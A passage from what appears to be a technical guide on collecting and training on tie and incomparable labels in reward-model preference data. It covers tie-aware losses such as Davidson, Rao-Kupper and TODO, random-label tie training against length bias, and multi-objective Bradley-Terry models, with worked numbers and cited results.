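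Noise correction gives no protection, because it assumes that errors are random. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) illustrates how much this assumption matters in a related setting, reinforcement learning from labels on a language model's own answers. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the training updates intact, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it.

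A developer who has measured the tie-breaker can correct for it in the soft label. In the earlier example, a shared preference for length left A with 46 of 100 votes, so the raw vote share would give A a soft label of 0.46. Splitting the 60 undecided votes evenly raises the label to 0.70 and restores A's lead. The developer can get the numbers for this correction from the two-group comparison described earlier.

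## Recording ties and training on them

A developer who can still change the labelling form can stop forcing annotators to choose. If annotators can answer "tie", they don't need a way to break ties, so a shared habit of picking the longer response is less likely to affect the labels. The developer then has to decide which answers to offer and how to train on them.

### Which answers to offer

| Answer | Use in training | Main risk |
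| --- | --- | --- |
| "Equally good" | Pull the margin towards zero | Annotators also press it for incomparable pairs, or to save effort |
| "Both good" | Pull the margin towards zero | One response may still be better |
| "Both bad" | Leave the pair out | One response may still be much worse |
| "Can't compare" | Leave the pair out, or model it as a separate outcome | Annotators also press it when the prompt is unclear or they lack knowledge |
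| "Slightly better" | Use a soft label or a lower weight | Annotators with no preference still have to pick a side |

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for answering "can't compare". The qualities of the responses may conflict, as in the two tenancy summaries, or the annotator may have too little information or an ambiguous request. A follow-up question can identify which reason applies. If an annotator couldn't check the deposit, the developer should give the pair to someone who has the contract.

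The usual objection to a tie button is that it is the easiest answer to give. An annotator paid per pair can press it without reading either response, and NVIDIA's researchers left the midpoint out of one of their scales to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Developers can make a tie take as much work as a choice, for example by asking what each response does better. They can also mix in check pairs whose answers they already know.

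Check pairs must include clear winners as well as ties, because an extra option can cause errors in both directions. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models from 2025 a list of 150 comparisons between 100 items and asked whether one item was preferred to another. If no chain of comparisons linked the two items, the correct answer was that the preference couldn't be determined. The table shows the models' accuracy with and without an explicit "not enough information" option.

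| Model | No chain, without option | No chain, with option | Chain of nine steps, without option | Chain of nine steps, with option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option to abstain corrected every error on incomparable items, but it made three of the four models worse on comparable ones. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in a dataset have no winner, and a labeller abstains on all of those but also, wrongly, on two-thirds of the others. The labeller will abstain on 73% of all pairs, and only about a quarter of those will lack a winner. The models were making logical deductions rather than judging quality, so these error rates don't carry over to annotators.

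With check pairs, a developer can correct for both kinds of error:

share with no preference = (button rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose annotators press the tie button on 30% of all pairs, and on check pairs they press it for 90% of known ties and 10% of known clear pairs. The corrected share of ties is then 25%. This correction works only if the check pairs are about as hard as the real ones.

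Hosseini and colleagues also found that the models shared a tie-breaker. They gave each model a ranking of single items and asked it to choose between two sets where neither was better item by item. Every model chose the set containing the highest-ranked item in at least 80% of cases, usually without labeling this as an assumption. All four did so even when that set held only one item and the other was much larger. This resembles the rule that Slovic's students followed, and it means that several AI judges could choose the same response from a pair in which neither is better.

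Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, doubt that a tie option solves the problem, because it is hard to standardise how close two responses must be to count as tied. For their video reward model, annotators instead marked single videos as pass or fail on one quality at a time, such as physical plausibility. Five annotators agreed more on this task (kappa of 0.49) than on comparisons (0.35). They also didn't have to weigh qualities against each other, although the developer must still combine the results later.

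### How a tie enters the loss

The simplest way to train on a tie is to use a soft label of 0.5, which needs no new model of how annotators choose. The alternative is to give ties their own probability, as in the Rao-Kupper model or the one Davidson published in 1970:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + 2ν√(e^(r_A) × e^(r_B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(e^(r_A) × e^(r_B)) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + 2ν√(e^(r_A) × e^(r_B)))

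The parameter ν controls how common ties are. When two responses have equal scores, the chance of a tie is ν/(1 + ν), so half of such pairs tie when ν = 1. When ν = 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Rao and Kupper assumed that annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. Davidson instead required the odds of A beating B to depend only on the two scores, however common ties are, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

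Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's answer. The table shows how a tie label pushes on a margin in A's favour under this loss. Both tie models are set so that half of evenly matched pairs tie.

| Margin in A's favour | Soft label of 0.5 | Davidson (ν = 1) | Rao-Kupper (θ = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.67 |
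| 4 | −0.48 | −0.38 | −0.94 |

All three push the margin towards zero, and Rao-Kupper has the strongest effect. At a margin of 4, Rao-Kupper predicts only 5% ties, compared with 21% for Davidson's model, so under Rao-Kupper a tie there is strong evidence that the margin is wrong.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 annotators prefer A. The other 60 have no preference, but when forced to choose they mostly pick B because it is longer. The forced labels produce a margin of −0.16, which wrongly puts B ahead. If all 60 declare a tie instead, the margin is 0.97 under Rao-Kupper and 1.69 under Davidson, with the parameters fixed as in the table. Both margins correctly put A ahead, but their size depends on the model. To choose between the two models, a developer can compare how well they predict the tie rate on held-out pairs.

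### Does training on ties improve the assistant?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both models in DPO. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The researchers used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as the winner. For summarisation, they treated the pair with the smallest DPO margin for each prompt as tied.

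Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse on all three test sets, at nearly every distance from the model's starting behaviour. Adding them with either tie-aware loss did not reduce quality, and it kept the model closer to its starting behaviour. Theory predicts this closeness, because when people are evenly split between two responses, the ideal assistant keeps its old odds of writing each one. The experiments therefore show that ties are safe to include with a suitable loss, but they are weaker evidence that including ties is better than discarding them.

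The tie-aware loss in *TODO* follows the Rao-Kupper model. Guo and colleagues set its parameter so that about 24% of evenly matched pairs tie, close to the rates on Chatbot Arena. They used training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, replacing up to 30% of the clear pairs with ties. The table gives MT-bench scores out of 10.

| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
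| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but the ties don't seem to explain much of this. With no ties in the data, TODO is DPO with a margin term of 0.5, and that version had the largest lead over DPO on Mistral. More ties lowered Mistral's scores under both losses. For Llama 3, a 20% share of ties worked best, though the differences were small.

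Guo and colleagues found a clearer benefit with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When ties made up 17% of the data, TODO's MT-bench score rose from 5.52 to 5.83, and its accuracy on test pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. DPO's score also rose, from 5.50 to 5.71, but its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. These are more relevant to forced choices than the UltraFeedback results because people decided which pairs were ties.

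*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) reports that small AI labellers that could declare ties produced better-aligned models than human experts or large language models that had to pick a winner. It also sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad" to give the model more guidance. The comparison changes both the answer format and the labeller, so it does not show that small models would beat experts who could also declare ties. Still, it suggests that a developer should try adding a tie option before paying for better labellers.

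Lian and colleagues use ties for a different purpose, which is to keep the scores of passing videos close together. They build training pairs from their pass and fail labels, with a target of 1 when a passing video is paired with a failing one and 0.5 when two passing videos are paired. Without the tied pairs, the loss does not limit how far apart the scores of passing videos can be. A reward model could give a few of them very high scores for some irrelevant feature, and a video generator trained on those scores would learn to produce that feature. Adding the ties concentrated the scores of passing videos.

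They do not tie two failing videos, because one may be much worse than the other. The same reasoning applies to a form with "both good" and "both bad" buttons. But two good responses can also differ in quality, and a target of 0.5 trains the reward model to ignore the difference. That may be acceptable for videos with no deformed limbs, but it is less acceptable for essays that could still improve.

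### Why random labels can reduce a length bias

Recording ties stops annotators from adding length bias to new labels, but it doesn't remove length bias from old data. For old data, Moya and colleagues propose tie training. The developer creates pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in a spurious feature, labels the winner of each pair at random, and adds the pairs to the existing data without changing the loss function.

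Forced coin flips add noise because they hide information about which response is better. Random labels on these new pairs don't have that problem, since neither response is better. They help because of their effect on the weight the reward model gives to length. If that weight is positive, the model will predict that the longer response wins, but the random label will favor the shorter one half the time. On average, training therefore moves the weight towards zero.

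In the simplest case, if the margins are small, tie training reduces the spurious weight to at most this fraction of its old value:

s / (s + (1 − s)k)

Here s is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and k is the average squared spurious difference in the ties divided by that in the ordinary pairs. Ties with large spurious differences therefore work better. The next table applies the exact loss to the earlier example with 30% undecidable pairs. The last column shows how much extra length a response needs to outscore one that is a unit better.

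| Training data | Weight on length | Weight on quality | Extra length needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs only | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.5 units |
| 30 ties added per 100 pairs, one unit apart in length | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.0 units |
| 30 ties added per 100 pairs, three units apart in length | 0.12 | 2.95 | 25 units |

The labels must favour each response equally often. If the developer always recorded the shorter response as the winner, the model would learn to prefer short ones. Using a soft label of 0.5, or including every pair in both directions, has the same average effect as choosing winners at random and avoids chance imbalances.

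Moya and colleagues tested this on their synthetic hotel comparisons. They chose ties in which the hotels were nearly equal in quality but differed as much as possible in irrelevant features such as lobby size. Training on these ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% on test data where the correlation between those features and quality was reversed, and from 74.0% to 82.9% where the features were uncorrelated with quality. Accuracy stayed at about 92% on data like the original training set. In their smaller neural network, ties raised accuracy in the reversed case from about 25% to 70%.

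Those are large gains, but the researchers knew which features were irrelevant because they had designed the data. They suggest two ways to build ties for real responses:

- If the developer suspects particular features, such as length or formatting, rewrite a response to change only those.
- If the developer has no suspects, pair responses from different prompts, which may vary many irrelevant features at once.

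A developer can use the same kind of rewrites to train a reward model and to test it for length bias, provided some are held out of training for the test. Near-ties work too, which matters because padding usually makes a response slightly worse. Building reliable ties at scale is still an open problem.

### Choosing which ties to add

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of ties needed by first training a model on the ordinary pairs and then using it to choose among candidate ties. If the model already scores both responses in a tie equally, adding that tie wastes computation because there is nothing to correct.

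Their more computationally demanding method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The estimate combines how strongly the tie pushes the model and in which direction, after allowing for how the rest of the model would adjust. The method can therefore avoid ties that would increase the reliance. The simpler method picks the ties with the largest margins in either direction, which requires only scoring the responses. The researchers prove that, among methods that use only these scores, it is the best on average if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution.

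The cheaper method worked about as well or better in tests on data where the spurious features pointed to the wrong response. The tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two tasks.

| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 largest-margin ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe and unsafe responses with added emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

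In the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. In the emoji task, the safe response was always the right choice and the researchers created ties by removing emojis, so they could be fairly sure that both versions were equally good.

Developers working with real responses can be less sure that two responses are equal. A large margin between them may reveal a bias, but it may also mean that a rewrite dropped a fact and the reward model scored it lower for that reason. Selecting the ties with the largest margins will tend to pick out such mistakes, and random labels on them would train the model to ignore a real difference. Someone should therefore check a sample of the selected ties before training.

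### Incomparable pairs are not suitable ties

The theorem requires the responses in each tie to match on every real quality. Incomparable pairs don't meet this requirement, even though annotators have no overall preference between the two responses. For example, one of the tenancy summaries is more accurate and the other is more complete. Training on random labels for such pairs pushes the model to count an error and an omission equally.

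Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a summary with one fewer error, and 70% prefer one with one fewer omission, when nothing else differs. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair learns a penalty of 2.20 for an error and 0.85 for an omission. The developer then adds a third set of pairs, as large as each of the first two, in which one summary has an extra error and the other an extra omission. Annotators can't compare these summaries, so they label them at random. The penalties become 1.55 and 1.24, and the model now predicts that 82% of annotators prefer the summary with one fewer error and 78% the one with one fewer omission. Fitting the random labels has made the model less accurate on the two comparisons that annotators could make.

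Leaving out the incomparable pairs keeps the original penalties, but the model will then predict that 79% of annotators prefer an omission to an error. Although no pair of penalties fits all three comparisons, leaving out the incomparable pairs at least preserves the preferences annotators do have.

To remove a length bias from such data, a developer can pad summary A and pair the padded version with the original, then do the same with summary B. The two versions in each pair are equally accurate and complete and differ only in length, so labeling the pairs at random affects only the weight on length.

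### Giving incomparability its own outcome

Drago and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each option several scores, one per quality. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model predicts four answers: A is better, B is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. With two qualities, let δ₁ and δ₂ be A's leads over B on each. The model gives every answer a strength:

- A is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
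- B is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equal: a
- Incomparable: b + c × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2

It raises e to each strength and divides by the total to get probabilities. The constants a and b set how readily annotators give the last two answers, and c sets how sensitive they are to conflict between the qualities. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the model predicts:

| A's lead on accuracy and completeness | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
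| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and 3 | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 4 and −3 | 10% | 4% | 16% | 70% |

In the last two rows, as in the small-improvement argument, making A somewhat more accurate doesn't settle the choice, and "incomparable" remains the most likely answer. With a single quality and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's.

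This flexibility makes training harder. Leads of 3 and −3 fit the answer "incomparable" as well as leads of −3 and 3 do, but the average of the two pairs, 0 and 0, fits it badly. The loss therefore isn't convex in the leads, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues prove that any model that behaves reasonably in these extreme cases has this problem.

The method also makes the annotators' task harder, because they must distinguish "equal" from "incomparable" and use "incomparable" only for real conflicts between qualities, not for confusing prompts. The developer must decide in advance how many qualities there are and describe them to the annotators. The theory assumes a single annotator with consistent preferences, so disagreement between annotators could be mistaken for a conflict between qualities.

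Even with unlimited data, the four answers don't fully determine the separate scores. With two qualities, the developer can't tell from the answers which score is accuracy and which is completeness, or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of scores fit equally well. The number of qualities also limits what the model can guarantee. With more than three, no value of c can ensure both that strong conflicts are called incomparable and that a response that is better on everything is more likely to win than to be called incomparable. Lambert's lecture lists five qualities. Separate ratings of accuracy and completeness would help to identify the scores, but collecting them would cost more.

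When a policy is trained on several rewards, the best policies form a Pareto front, the set of policies that can't improve on one quality without losing on another. The developer can pick a point on it by choosing weights, such as 70% for accuracy and 30% for completeness, and then training on the weighted sum as usual. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two qualities, if the learned model predicts annotators' answers perfectly, every policy found this way is also optimal for some weighting of the true rewards. But trying different weights may miss part of the front.

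The only demonstration is in a simple grid world, so it is unclear how well this would work for language models. If it worked, a developer could train several assistants with different weights, or one that accepts the weights as an input. A tenant planning to move out could then get the summary with the notice period, and one about to sign could get the summary with the correct deposit.
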